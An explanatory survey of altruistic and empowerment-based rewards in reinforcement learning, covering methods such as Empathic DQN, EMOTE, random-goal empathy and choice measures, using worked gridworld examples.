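# Adding an altruistic reward to a sparse task reward in reinforcement learning

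## What does it mean to add an altruistic reward to a sparse task reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and the task's designer decides when it is high. Many tasks have only one natural point at which to give a reward, such as the end of a won game, and the reward is zero the rest of the time. Researchers call such a reward sparse, and an untrained agent can act for a very long time without earning it.

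One remedy is to also reward the agent for something other than completing the task. Designers who do this mostly reward novelty, so that the agent keeps visiting states it has not seen. An agent receives an altruistic reward for making another agent better off. This might lead it to discoveries that help with its own task. The designer might also want the agent to help others regardless of the task, and these two aims are easy to confuse.

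### A robot and a distant room

A robot starts in the entrance hall of a building and has to find a target room ten doors away. The hall and every room on the route have four doors each, one leading onward and three leading back to the hall. The robot receives a task reward of 1 when it enters the target room and 0 at every other step.

The *state* is the robot's situation, here simply the room it is in, and an *action* is a choice of door. A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each state, the action to take (or a probability for each action). The robot's objective is the *return*, the sum of rewards over an episode with later rewards counting for less:

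$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a robot that enters the distant room on its tenth step gets a return of about 0.91, and one that enters on its thirtieth gets about 0.75. An *optimal policy* has the highest expected return, and in this building it picks the onward door every time.

Learning stalls in Q-learning, for example, which is one of the standard algorithms in Yuan (2022), *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. Q-learning keeps an estimate of the return for each door in each room. After every step, it moves the estimate for the door just used toward the reward just received plus $\gamma$ times the best estimate in the new room. If all the estimates start at zero, they stay there until the robot happens to pick ten right doors in a row, because every step before that gives a reward of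 0 and leads to a room where every estimate is 0. A robot choosing at random takes about 1.4 million steps on average to do this, and an eleventh door would make the wait four times as long. The first success raises only the estimate for the last door. The estimate for the door before it rises the next time the robot uses that door, and so on back to the hall.

Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the common fix of replacing the robot's yes-or-no reward with a penalty for distance from the goal. The designer then has to measure distance correctly, because a room that shares a wall with the goal may still be many doors away. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) states the general trade-off that sparse rewards are easy to specify accurately but hard to learn from, while dense rewards give more feedback but are harder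 to specify accurately. Some gains in learning speed avoid this trade-off. Many reward functions share the same optimal behaviour, and Sowerby (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, found that penalising each step teaches that behaviour faster than rewarding the goal does.

### Which kind of sparsity does the harm

A reward can be sparse in two ways. In *Spatial but Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, Vastola and Rajan (2026) call a reward spatially sparse when few actions earn much of it, and temporally sparse when it arrives only after a sequence of actions. They vary the two separately in a model simple enough to solve on paper. An agent chooses a series of velocities, which add up to its final position. Its reward is a narrow bump around a target, minus a small penalty for effort. Narrowing the bump makes the reward spatially sparser, and splitting the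 journey into more steps makes it temporally sparser.

Spatial sparsity caused nearly all of the slowdown in learning. For an agent that starts far from the target, learning time grows exponentially with the squared distance. Distance here is measured in units of the target's effective size, which includes the agent's random exploration. According to the paper's formula, moving the target from four units away to six multiplies the learning time by several thousand. Learning time also grows exponentially with the number of spatial dimensions. It does not grow with the number of time steps. An agent with many steps first learns to hit the target and then straightens its path, which is comparatively quick.

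However, the model makes temporal sparsity easier to handle than it is in the ten-door building. The model's agent commits to its whole sequence of moves in advance, and only their sum decides whether it hits the target, so a later move can make up for a bad early one. In the ten-door building, one wrong door undoes all the right ones before it, so success necessarily becomes rarer as the route gets longer. Vastola and Rajan do not claim that their result holds in every environment, and they expect more complicated dynamics where earlier actions affect later states.

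The probability of hitting the target at all, which governs their equations, does seem to carry over. Widening the agent's exploration along the direction of its remaining error reduced the dependence on distance from exponential to cubic. That fix uses the direction of the target, which a robot in an unfamiliar building does not have. An added reward is useful early in training if it makes the first success more likely, but it also has to do this without information about where success lies.

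*Explore Beyond the Boundary Using Entropic Information* (2026) tests exploration methods on simulated bodies under two altered reward schemes. The "sparse" scheme gives a reward of 1 only when the agent meets a set condition. The "delayed" scheme adds up the ordinary rewards and gives the total every so many steps, so almost any behaviour still produces an informative reward. If Vastola and Rajan are right, a method's success under delayed reward is weak evidence that it will work under sparse reward.

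### Paying for novelty

An *intrinsic reward* is an added reward that the agent or its training code computes, unlike the *extrinsic reward* that the designer attaches to the task. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) gives the usual formula, which multiplies the intrinsic reward by a weight and adds it to the task reward. Some researchers train on the intrinsic reward alone, as *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) points out.

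The simplest novelty bonus is based on counts. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) analyses a version in which an observation that the agent has already made $N$ times gives a bonus of $1/\sqrt{N+1}$. The first sighting gives 1, the fourth gives 0.5 and the hundredth gives 0.1. In the ten-door building, the bonus for the entrance hall soon falls close to zero, while a room six doors in that the robot has seen twice still gives 0.58. The bonus therefore leads the robot down the route, although it contains no information about the goal.

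A novelty bonus can also draw a robot somewhere useless. Researchers call the standard failure the noisy-TV problem, after a screen of static that keeps producing something new. Viteri and colleagues prove that it occurs in a simple example. A machine has an alarm that may ring some day. At startup the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then leaves the display dark, and playing with a display of random digits and colours. If the agent has at least 64 steps to collect the count bonus, every policy that maximises the bonus skips the inspection. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) also argues that novelty wears off as the agent learns, so the agent has to keep training on a changing reward, which uses up experience.

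### Paying for another agent's benefit

The building now has a second robot, which carries parcels and cannot open doors. The first robot is the *helper* and the second is the *recipient*. An *altruistic term* is an added reward that rises when the recipient is estimated to be better off. For example, the helper might receive this reward whenever it opens a door that was blocking a delivery.

The training code can add an altruistic reward in exactly the way it adds a novelty bonus. But while a novelty bonus depends on the helper's own history, an altruistic reward depends on another agent's situation, which the helper may see poorly and often has to estimate. An altruistic reward also need not fade with repetition, since the hundredth blocked delivery matters as much to the recipient as the first. This makes the signal steadier, but it also means the altruistic reward can compete with the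 task indefinitely.

The altruistic term helps the robot find its distant room if the parcels are going to rooms deep inside the building, because opening doors for them takes the robot along its own route. If the parcels are all going to a cupboard off the entrance hall, the term keeps the robot in the hall.

The most direct estimate of the recipient's situation is the recipient's own reward. *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (2018) adds an intrinsic social term to each player's environment reward. A reward network computes this term from the rewards that the players have recently received or expect to receive.

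Two agents also need a more general framework. The single-robot problem is a *Markov decision process*, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) defines its extension, the *Markov game*, in which each agent has its own actions and reward function, and the next state depends on the current state and all the agents' actions. If all the agents share one reward function, the game is fully cooperative, and adding the recipient's reward to the helper's would only count the same reward twice. If two agents' rewards always sum to zero, the helper can raise the recipient's reward only by lowering its own. An altruistic term is useful in the mixed cases between these. Learning is also harder in those cases, because the helper's environment keeps changing while the recipient learns,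 and the helper's best policy depends on what the recipient does.

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, model social behaviour as a Markov game. Each agent's effective reward is its own reward plus the average reward of the others multiplied by an altruism level. At 0 the agent ignores the others, at 1 it weighs their average reward equally with its own, and below 0 it gains from their losses. A two-player game is fully cooperative when both levels are 1 and zero-sum when both are −1. Confusingly, they reserve "intrinsic" for the agent's own preferences before any concern for others, so their intrinsic reward excludes the altruistic part.

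### "Intrinsic" does not mean "for its own sake"

The word "intrinsic" was already ambiguous. Psychologists call an activity intrinsically motivated when someone does it for its own sake, while engineers often use "intrinsic" for any reward that arises inside the agent. Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, illustrate the difference with a child doing homework. A child who fears punishment has an external reason. A child who wants a good job one day has an internal reason, but the homework is still a means to an end. Only a child who enjoys the problems is intrinsically motivated.

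An altruistic term is intrinsic in the engineers' sense because the training code computes it, but that does not make it intrinsic in the psychologists' sense. Oudeyer and Kaplan, drawing on the psychologist Daniel Berlyne, count a motivation as intrinsic when it rests on comparing pieces of information regardless of what the information means. Their definition includes the search for surprise but not the search for food. It would also exclude a reward for someone else's welfare, because that reward depends on what the information means.

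Barto (2012) notes in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* that all of an animal's reward signals arise inside it, even the one that follows a pat on the head, which is another reason not to rely on the distinction between internal and external rewards. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis, Barto and colleagues) concludes that rewards lie on a continuum, according to how directly the rewarded behaviour serves evolutionary success. For an artificial agent, the designer's objective takes the place of evolutionary success.

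A reward for benefiting others also does not show that the agent has a benevolent motive. The helper may open a door because doing so has earned reward, or because the open door shortens its own route. Villin and Dimitrakakis note that the same behaviour could come from a wish to help, harm or manipulate. They also prove that watching agents in a single group leaves the agents' own rewards ambiguous, even if the observer knows how altruistic each agent is. Watching the same agents in several groups can resolve this. When they tried to generate altruistic behaviour from estimates that had not separated an agent's own reward from its altruism, the result could be adversarial. Knowing a trained agent's reward function does not settle what the agent has come to value.

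### An aid to learning or part of the goal

A designer can add an altruistic term as an aid for learning a task that has nothing to do with the recipient, or as a lasting part of the objective because they want the recipient to benefit.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) make the general case for using added rewards as training aids in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*. They let the agent train on a different reward from the one the designer cares about, but judge it only by the designer's. In one experiment, a simulated bird hunts for worms in three dead-end corridors and cannot see a worm until it is on top of it. The task reward pays only for eating worms, at 1 per worm. A bird trained on this reward alone ate about 9 worms per million steps, compared with 6,000 for a bird moving at random. When Sorg and colleagues added a bonus for actions the bird had not taken recently, weighted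 almost seven times as heavily as eating, the bird ate about 74,500. A bird that could remember where it had already looked ate 115,300.

That bonus rewarded the bird for taking actions it had neglected and benefited nobody else, so it shows that an added reward can help with a sparse task, but not that an altruistic one would. It also worked by making up for a weakness in the learner. In a companion experiment, where the bird could see the worm but plan only a few steps ahead, the benefit disappeared once the bird could plan far enough to reach any worm. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from a reward other than the designer's own.

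An altruistic reward used only as a training aid should therefore not bias the agent's final behaviour. The designer can fade it out during training, or use potential-based shaping, which rewards only changes in a score assigned to each state and leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Ordinary bonuses lack this guarantee, as *Can Jev be Your Q or Policy in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) notes of the novelty bonuses it tests. A fair test of the aid compares only task return, against an agent trained on the sparse reward alone and preferably also against one trained with a novelty bonus.

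If the trained helper stops for five steps to hold a door and reaches the distant room on its fifteenth step instead of its tenth, its task return falls from 0.91 to 0.87. If the designer wanted the altruistic reward only as a training aid, the door-holding is *distortion*, an unintended change in the policy. A designer who wanted a helpful robot would accept the lower return and would instead see a failure if the robot stopped holding doors after training. Testing that robot requires measuring the recipient's gain directly, as well as the task return, because the altruistic term only estimates that gain.

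## How can an agent estimate what is good for someone else?

To reward the helper for benefiting the parcel robot, the training code has to assign a number to that benefit. When it cannot read that number directly, the most convenient way to estimate it is from the helper's own experience of what is good and bad.

### When the helper can see the recipient's reward

The simplest altruistic term is the recipient's own reward, with a weight $b$:

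$$r = r_{\text{helper}} + b\, r_{\text{recipient}}$$

If the parcel robot earns 1 per delivery and $b$ is 0.5, every delivery earns the helper 0.5. This works in a simulation, where one program computes everyone's rewards, and for a fleet of robots whose owner trains them together, but rarely elsewhere. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) points out that people cannot see how rewarding an experience is for someone else, and that different manufacturers have no reason to make their self-driving cars report their objectives to one another.

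An observed reward is only an estimate of benefit. If the parcel robot's designer rewarded deliveries and forgot about wear on the wheels, the helper will ignore that wear too.

A helper may also know roughly what the recipient wants without seeing its rewards. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) gives the helper a set of reward functions that the recipient might have, with a probability for each, and adds the expected reward to the helper's own. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the parcels are going deep into the building and a 30% chance that they are going to the cupboard off the hall. Opening a deep door earns the parcel robot 1 if the parcels are going deep and 0 otherwise. Its expected reward is therefore 0.7, which adds 0.35 to the helper's reward when $b = 0.5$. If the recipient acts only after the helper has finished, the method instead uses value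 functions, which give the recipient's expected return from the state that the helper leaves behind. A cautious version uses only the value function that gives the lowest return. The designer has to supply the probabilities, because the method does not estimate them.

An agent can know what another needs and still not help. Yoshida and Man (2025) tested this in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* with two simulated animals whose energy is either high or low. High energy drops to low with probability 0.1 at each step, and only food restores it. One animal, the helper, holds all the food and at each step either eats or passes food to its partner, which cannot act. The helper's reward is not sparse, because it changes with every rise and fall in the helper's own energy. When the reward depended only on its own energy, the helper rarely passed food, even though it could see its partner's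 energy. When Yoshida and Man added the partner's need to the helper's own with a weight of 0.5, the helper kept both animals fed. If it could not see the partner's energy, it passed food often as a precaution. If it could, it passed food mainly when the partner's energy was low.

In a further experiment, the helper had to infer its partner's energy from an outward "expression", five numbers that a fixed network computed from the partner's internal state. The helper learned a decoder that recovered its own energy from its own expression, then applied that decoder to its partner's expression. Helping emerged as the decoding improved. The decoder also worked on the partner because Yoshida and Man had given both animals the same expression network.

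### Putting the helper in the recipient's place

A stronger form of this assumption is that the recipient would value a situation just as the helper would. Estimating someone's benefit this way is called projection. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) adds projection to a deep Q-network (DQN), a version of Q-learning in which a neural network estimates the return for each action.

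Their agent, Empathic DQN, has two such networks. The selfish network $Q$ estimates the helper's own return. The empathic network $Q_{\text{emp}}$ chooses the actions. Each step of training goes as follows:

1. The helper takes the action that $Q_{\text{emp}}$ rates highest, apart from occasional random actions for exploration. It receives a reward $r$ and arrives in a new state $s'$.
2. The training code builds a second state, $s'_{\text{swap}}$, in which the helper and the recipient have changed places.
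3. The selfish network moves toward the usual Q-learning target, $y = r + \gamma \max_{a} Q(s', a)$.
4. The empathic network moves toward a weighted average of that target and the value of the swapped state:

$$y_{\text{emp}} = (1-w)\,y + w\,\gamma \max_{a} Q(s'_{\text{swap}}, a)$$

Here $w$ is the share given to the recipient. Bussmann and colleagues set it through a "selfishness" parameter equal to $1-w$. When $w=0$, the agent is an ordinary DQN.

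Suppose $w = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. One action has a selfish target of 0.90 but leaves the recipient in a position that the helper would value at 0.20, so its empathic target is 0.55. Another has a selfish target of 0.85 and leaves the recipient in a position that the helper would value at 0.80, so its empathic target is 0.82. The helper takes the second action, giving up 0.05 of its own return.

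Both halves of the empathic target depend on the selfish network, which has learned only from the helper's own task reward. Until the helper first earns a sparse reward, that network has no basis for rating one position above another, so the altruistic half cannot guide the helper to its first success. For sparse rewards, Bussmann and colleagues suggest also using the swapped states to give the helper a bonus for reaching states like those the other agent visits, since that agent may have found something valuable. They did not test this bonus, which would reward the helper for following the other agent rather than for helping it.

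### A cat and nine batteries

Bussmann and colleagues ran their experiments in two small gridworlds. In one, a robot shares a room with a cat that wanders at random. When they collide, the one above or to the right harms the other. The episode ends if the robot is harmed, and the cat leaves the room if it is harmed. The robot earns 1 for every step it survives, up to 500 steps, so the task reward is dense. Bussmann and colleagues compared agents at several levels of selfishness with an ordinary DQN and a DQN that loses 100 points for harming the cat, averaging five runs of each.

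The less selfish robots harmed the cat less often. They also learned more slowly and survived for fewer steps on average, because a selfish robot could get rid of the cat, which was the only danger in the room. The less selfish robots did eventually learn to survive without harming it. The explicit penalty also reduced harm, but the designer had to know in advance that harming cats was bad, whereas Empathic DQN needed only the robot's own experience of being harmed.

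The other gridworld contains a robot, a human who moves at random, and nine batteries. For each of them, the first battery collected is worth 1, the second 0.9, the third 0.8 and so on. If the robot takes all nine, it earns 5.4, while a split of five and four earns them 7.4 in total. Equality is defined as twice the smaller total divided by the sum of both, so a split of six and three scores 0.75 and equal totals score 1. As a baseline, Bussmann and colleagues trained a DQN with its reward multiplied by the current equality.

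The less selfish the robot was, the fewer batteries it took. It hoarded them with $w = 0$ and took fewer than the human with $w = 0.75$. Equality was highest when the robot weighted both parties equally.

These results come from favourable conditions. The cat and the human shared the robot's interests because the designers had given all three the same vulnerability and the same scale of battery values. Hand-written code also constructed the swapped view, even when the cat was outside the robot's field of view.

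### The cat and the charging plug

Bussmann and colleagues give an example in which projection fails. A robot may earn reward for plugging itself into a wall socket, but a cat does not benefit from being near one. Empathic DQN would still rate the cat as better off near the socket. Two people may similarly disagree about whether a food is delicious or disgusting.

In the ten-door building, a trained helper would rate the parcel robot as best off next to the distant target room, wherever its parcels were going. Differences in ability cause a similar error. The parcel robot cannot open doors, but the helper's value network has learned from a robot that can. The network would not count a closed door as an obstacle to the parcel robot, so the helper would have little reason to open it.

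Bussmann and colleagues suggest projecting only rewards that many kinds of agent share, such as physical harm, or only negative rewards. They also suggest letting the recipient signal when something has gone badly for it. They proposed these ideas for later work, but most of the methods that followed used other approaches.

### Learning the recipient's tastes from its behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from what an agent does to the rewards that would explain it. Senadeera, Karimpanal and colleagues (2022), in *Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use it to avoid assuming that the recipient shares the helper's goals. A network learns to predict the recipient's actions, and the method treats its scores as the recipient's estimated returns $\hat Q$. It then recovers a reward by running the Q-learning equation in reverse:

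$$\hat r(s,a) = \hat Q(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q(s',a')$$

The training code rescales these rewards to the size of the helper's own and mixes the two. It gives the recipient a larger share when the recipient's prospects are worse than the helper's. In the smallest Pacman game, the recipient was the ghost. Its share was 0.73 for actions that harmed it and 0.14 for actions that got Pacman killed. The task reward was dense because Pacman earned points for every pellet. The sympathetic Pacman harmed the ghost less than a selfish one did and also won more often, perhaps because always avoiding the ghost is a simpler policy to learn.

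The inferred rewards depended heavily on the layout. In two other games, the helper could give up 1 point to open a door for a recipient that was collecting pellets. The inferred value of an open door to the recipient was 10.8 when the recipient was locked behind it, but −2.3 when only one of its pellets was behind it. The open door helped in both games, but in the second the benefit often came much later. The inferred value of the pellets themselves was positive, and the helper still opened the door, though less often.

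Behaviour leaves rewards ambiguous, since an agent that walks from A to B may like B or dislike A. In *EMOTE*, Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues (2023) narrow the possibilities with a more flexible form of projection. They compare it to someone who loves chocolate and hates liquorice watching a friend enjoy liquorice. The observer can make sense of the friend's pleasure by imagining that the liquorice is chocolate.

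An "imagination network" does this substitution by altering the recipient's view of the game. It is trained to change the view as little as possible while making the helper's own value network select the action that the recipient took. For example, if the helper collects green pellets and the recipient walks left toward a red one, swapping the colours explains the move. The helper then uses its own value for going left in the altered view as its estimate of the recipient's value, and calculates the recipient's reward from that estimate with the reversed equation.

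The 2024 version of *EMOTE*, by Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues, compares the method with their earlier Sympathy agent. The helper earns points for each pellet, so the task reward is again fairly dense. One version of the imagination network changes the view feature by feature, and the other changes the whole image. The last column shows a hand-written substitution that swaps the pellet colours and hides the button.

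| Game | What the rate measures | Selfish | Sympathy | EMOTE, by feature | EMOTE, whole image | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient locked in | Door opened | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| One of its pellets locked away | Door opened | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Both collect pellets and can harm | Recipient harmed | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Recipient only tries to harm | Recipient harmed | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

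EMOTE's clearest gains over Sympathy are in the second and third games. Most of these rates have a margin of ±0.1 or more, so the smaller differences mean little. In the door games, the considerate helpers won at least as often as the selfish one. In the last game, the selfish helper won 73% of the time, the EMOTE helpers 44–47% and the Sympathy helper 31%.

Surprisingly, EMOTE opened the door twice as often as the hand-written substitution when one pellet was locked away. The recipient often walked toward the door, which was just behind the button that opens it. In the imagined views, the network sometimes replaced this button with one of the helper's own pellets, as if the button were the recipient's goal. Some of the extra help may therefore have come from a misreading that happened to favour opening the door.

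EMOTE reaches a single answer by assuming that every feature one agent values has a counterpart that the other values about equally. Watching where the recipient walks cannot confirm this, since someone who mildly likes liquorice would make the same choices as someone who loves it. Senadeera and colleagues acknowledge that the method works poorly when the recipient's goals are more varied than the helper's or have no counterpart among them. For example, a robot rewarded only for charging has no counterpart for most of what a cat wants.

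### Replacing the helper's goal with random ones

Inferring what is good for someone from their behaviour also requires them to act, and a person stuck in a container may be unable to move. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for this situation and tests it on a version of a Chinese story in which the boy Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in.

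The method does not project the helper's task reward. It generates 30 random reward functions, each of which assigns arbitrary values between 0 and 1, and learns a value function $Q_i$ for each from the helper's ordinary experience. It then puts the helper in the other person's position and compares an action $a$ with doing nothing, written $\varnothing$:

$$R_{\text{emp}}(s,a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[Q_i(s^{\text{others}},a) - Q_i(s^{\text{others}},\varnothing)\Big]$$

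Smashing the vat that someone is trapped in raises the average reward they can get across random reward functions, because they can then move around and reach whatever each function rewards. Rewards based on the number of options open to the recipient use a similar idea. With random reward functions, the cat gets no special credit for being near a plug, because charging is a goal only by chance.

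Tong and colleagues also subtract a penalty $R_{\text{nse}}$ for side effects, computed from the same 30 value functions in the helper's own position. It counts only the reductions in value compared with doing nothing. The full reward is

$$R_{\text{total}} = \frac{R_{\text{env}} - \alpha R_{\text{nse}} + b R_{\text{emp}}}{(\alpha + b)/2}$$

where $R_{\text{env}}$ is the task reward. The division rescales everything equally, so it does not change which policy is best.

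The task reward is 1 for reaching a goal and −0.01 per step, so it is sparse apart from a small time penalty. However, the grid is only seven squares by five, and an ordinary DQN reached the goal in all six layouts. The experiment therefore tests whether the altruistic term produces a rescue, but not whether it helps with exploration.

In three layouts, the robot freed the trapped person in at most 3.5% of episodes with the task reward alone, and in at least 99.5% with the full reward, which adds an altruistic term and a side-effect penalty. In a fourth, the task reward alone produced a rescue 98.7% of the time, because the occupied vat stood on the shortest route to the goal. When Tong and colleagues removed only the altruistic term, the robot almost never rescued anyone. When they removed only the penalty, it rescued people reliably but smashed empty vats in its way. In the simplest layout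 with nobody trapped, the penalty raised the share of vats that survived from under 1% to 99%.

Tong and colleagues also tested Empathic DQN, which freed people close to its route but did badly when a rescue required a detour. Its update rule may be the reason. It computes the empathic target as if the helper will act selfishly from the next step on, so the first steps of a detour earn no credit for the rescue at the end. Tong and colleagues instead add their altruistic term to the reward, so ordinary Q-learning carries credit for the rescue back to those first steps.

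Random goals do not solve the problem that the robot and the person may have different abilities. Tong and colleagues designed the environment so that the robot also gets stuck if it enters a vat and can therefore share the trapped person's experience. A robot that could climb out would learn that vats are harmless and would have little reason to break one for someone else.

### Judging what happened to the recipient

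Mohamed and colleagues also use the helper's own reward, but more narrowly. Each agent learns a model that predicts its own reward from what it saw, what it did and what it saw next. During training, it receives another agent's experience without the rewards and uses the model to estimate them. If eating an apple has always earned the agent a reward of 1, it estimates that others also get a reward of 1 when they eat apples. The agent doesn't have to construct a swapped state, and it estimates the reward for an event that really happened.

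In Escape Room, one of their three games, an agent that pulls a lever gets a reward of −1. With five agents, at least three must pull at the same step to open a door, and every agent standing at the door then gets 10. The best possible total is 17. Agents without an altruistic term never learned to pull the lever. The best of the agents that estimated each other's rewards reached 17, as did agents that saw the true rewards.

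This game also exposed a problem with projection when rewards are sparse. An agent that has never been through the door hasn't learned about the reward there, so it can't recognise that reward when another agent gets there. When the method added only predicted rewards to the agent's own, the altruistic term stayed at zero for agents that never reached the door. Cooperation started when the method also added the agent's own estimate of the future return from the other's position. Agents can also forget a reward they no longer receive, so each one stores up to 2,048 of its past rewarded experiences and keeps training its model on them.

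In Clean Up, agents earn a reward of 1 per apple, and apples grow only if some agent cleans a river, which earns no reward. The estimates led to about as much production as the true rewards. In Commons Harvest, where apples stop growing back if the agents eat too many, the true rewards worked better. The reward model there learned mostly about the penalty of 50 for being hit by another agent's beam, and its estimates for apples were less accurate.

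Estimates of future rewards were less reliable than estimates of rewards just received. When each agent could see only the area around itself, the predicted rewards in Clean Up still correlated with the true ones at 0.98 to 0.99. But agents that were penalised for earning more or less than others stopped producing anything, because they misjudged the future value of positions in unfamiliar parts of the map. Adding the same estimates of the future to agents that saw the true rewards also reduced their production to zero. Empathic DQN depends on estimates of future value too, because it rates the recipient's whole position.

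Psychologists have found that people, too, overestimate how far others share their preferences. Mohamed and colleagues tested for a similar error by making apples worth 2 to two of the five agents in Clean Up and 1 to the rest. Each agent assumed that an apple was worth as much to the others as to itself. These groups produced about as much as groups that saw the true rewards, and their poorest members did better. But the agents that saw the true rewards also ignored the difference. In every group, the two agents that valued apples more ate about as many as the others. The test therefore could not show whether a wrong estimate would mislead an agent that would have acted on a correct one. It also covered only a difference in how much agents valued the same thing. Mohamed and colleagues accept that a model of one's own reward is not enough when two agents' rewards come from different events,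 as with the robot and the cat.

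## Can an agent help someone whose goals it does not know?

Projection and inverse reinforcement learning both try to estimate what the recipient values. Another approach rewards the helper for giving the recipient more options, without estimating the recipient's goal. If the parcel robot can reach two rooms with a door closed and five with it open, the helper earns a reward for opening the door, wherever the parcels are going.

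Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) trained helpers this way in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*. The reward is useful when the helper's own task reward is sparse because, unlike Empathic DQN's estimates, a count of the rooms the parcel robot can reach is informative before the helper has earned any task reward. This requires the helper to be able to predict how the parcel robot moves.

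### Why more options usually help

The case for this reward rests on instrumental convergence, the observation that agents with very different final goals tend to want some of the same intermediate things, such as freedom of movement. If the parcels are equally likely to be going to any of eight rooms, the parcel robot has a 25% chance of being able to deliver them when it can reach two rooms and a 62.5% chance when it can reach five. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Alexander Turner and others suggesting that most reward functions favour keeping more options open.

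This argument is about the average over possible goals, but the recipient has a particular goal. If the agent can open three deep rooms only by blocking the cupboard off the hall, doing so increases the number of reachable rooms but leaves a parcel robot delivering to the cupboard worse off. Counting rooms also treats every room as equally valuable, including any that nobody would want to enter.

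Some goals require giving up options. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a couple who decide to have a child and will then have far fewer choices of where to go on holiday. An assistant that protected their options might make it harder for them to have the child.

### Three measures of choice

Franzmeyer and colleagues define three measures. *Discrete choice* is the number of states the recipient can reach within $n$ steps. It counts a state the recipient is very unlikely to reach the same as one it can reach easily.

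*Entropic choice* takes probabilities into account. It is the entropy of the recipient's state $n$ steps ahead, where the entropy of a set of outcomes with probabilities $p_i$ is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is measured in bits. It is zero when the outcome is certain and goes up by one bit each time the number of equally likely outcomes doubles.

Entropic choice is conditioned on the helper's own actions, because otherwise the helper could earn the reward by behaving randomly. Suppose the parcel robot always rolls straight ahead, and the helper tosses a coin to decide whether to open the door in front of it. The parcel robot is then equally likely to end up in either of two rooms, which would count as one bit of choice without the conditioning, even though the parcel robot has chosen nothing. Conditioned on the helper's actions, the parcel robot's position is certain, so the score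 is zero.

*Immediate choice* is the entropy of the recipient's next action. It takes the least computation of the three measures, because the helper needs only the recipient's action probabilities and does not have to predict where the actions lead. A recipient equally likely to take any of four actions scores 2 bits. A recipient that takes one action 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time scores about 0.24 bits.

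A low score can mean that the parcel robot is trapped or that it is set on a particular destination. Immediate choice therefore rates a determined recipient as badly off, and the helper could raise the score by getting in the recipient's way. If the helper blocks the parcel robot's favourite door and the robot then picks at random among the other three, its score rises from 0.24 bits to 1.58. Entropic choice has the same weakness over longer horizons if it is calculated from how the recipient tends to act.

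### The door and the dead end

Franzmeyer and colleagues first tested these rewards in small gridworlds. They trained a recipient to walk to an apple, froze its policy, and then trained a helper whose reward was the recipient's choice. The helpers in these and their later experiments had no task of their own, so the results don't show how a choice reward interacts with a sparse task reward.

In one gridworld, a closed door separates the recipient from its apple, and the door opens only while someone stands on a switch outside. Franzmeyer and colleagues tried horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps, with discount factors of 0.1 and 0.7 for the helper. The helper learned to stand on the switch with longer horizons and the higher discount factor, but learned nothing useful with short horizons and the lower one. With a one-step horizon, the helper gains nothing from opening the door unless the recipient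 is right beside it.

In the other gridworld, the apple is at the closed end of a hallway. With a long horizon and the higher discount factor, the helper stayed out of the way. With a short horizon, it stood in the hallway's entrance, so the recipient couldn't reach the apple.

The measure explains this. On an open floor, a recipient that can move in four directions or stay put can reach 25 squares within three steps. In a hallway one square wide, it can reach at most 7, and fewer near the closed end. A helper with a horizon of three therefore treats the hallway as leaving the recipient little choice, and keeps the recipient out. With a horizon of twelve, the recipient has time to walk out again, so the helper treats the hallway as much less confining.

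Discrete and entropic choice led to the same behaviour in both gridworlds. Franzmeyer and colleagues recommend a long horizon and a high discount factor, which worked in both. These settings are enough for this hallway, but a longer one would need a longer horizon. If the dead end were a one-way door, going through it would count as a loss of options even with an unlimited horizon.

### Foraging and tag

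In level-based foraging, two agents must position themselves around an apple together to collect it. Franzmeyer and colleagues trained a pair with a shared reward for collecting apples, then replaced one of them with a helper rewarded only for how much choice the other agent had. The helper had to learn to cooperate without any reward for the apples.

In Tag, which has continuous movement, pursuers chase the recipient, a runaway, and helpers can protect it by obstructing them. A runaway with a pursuer close behind has few good moves, so keeping pursuers at a distance gives it more choice. Franzmeyer and colleagues compared helpers rewarded for giving the runaway more choice with helpers that received the runaway's own reward, which changes only when something goes wrong, such as the runaway being caught. The helpers rewarded for choice protected the runaway better.

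This result is surprising because the copied reward measures what the runaway wants more accurately than the choice reward does. Franzmeyer and colleagues attribute it to density. The copied reward is sparse, whereas the choice reward changes from moment to moment and so gives the helper feedback on every move. However, the sparse reward was the runaway's, so the experiment does not test whether a choice reward would help an agent find a sparse reward of its own.

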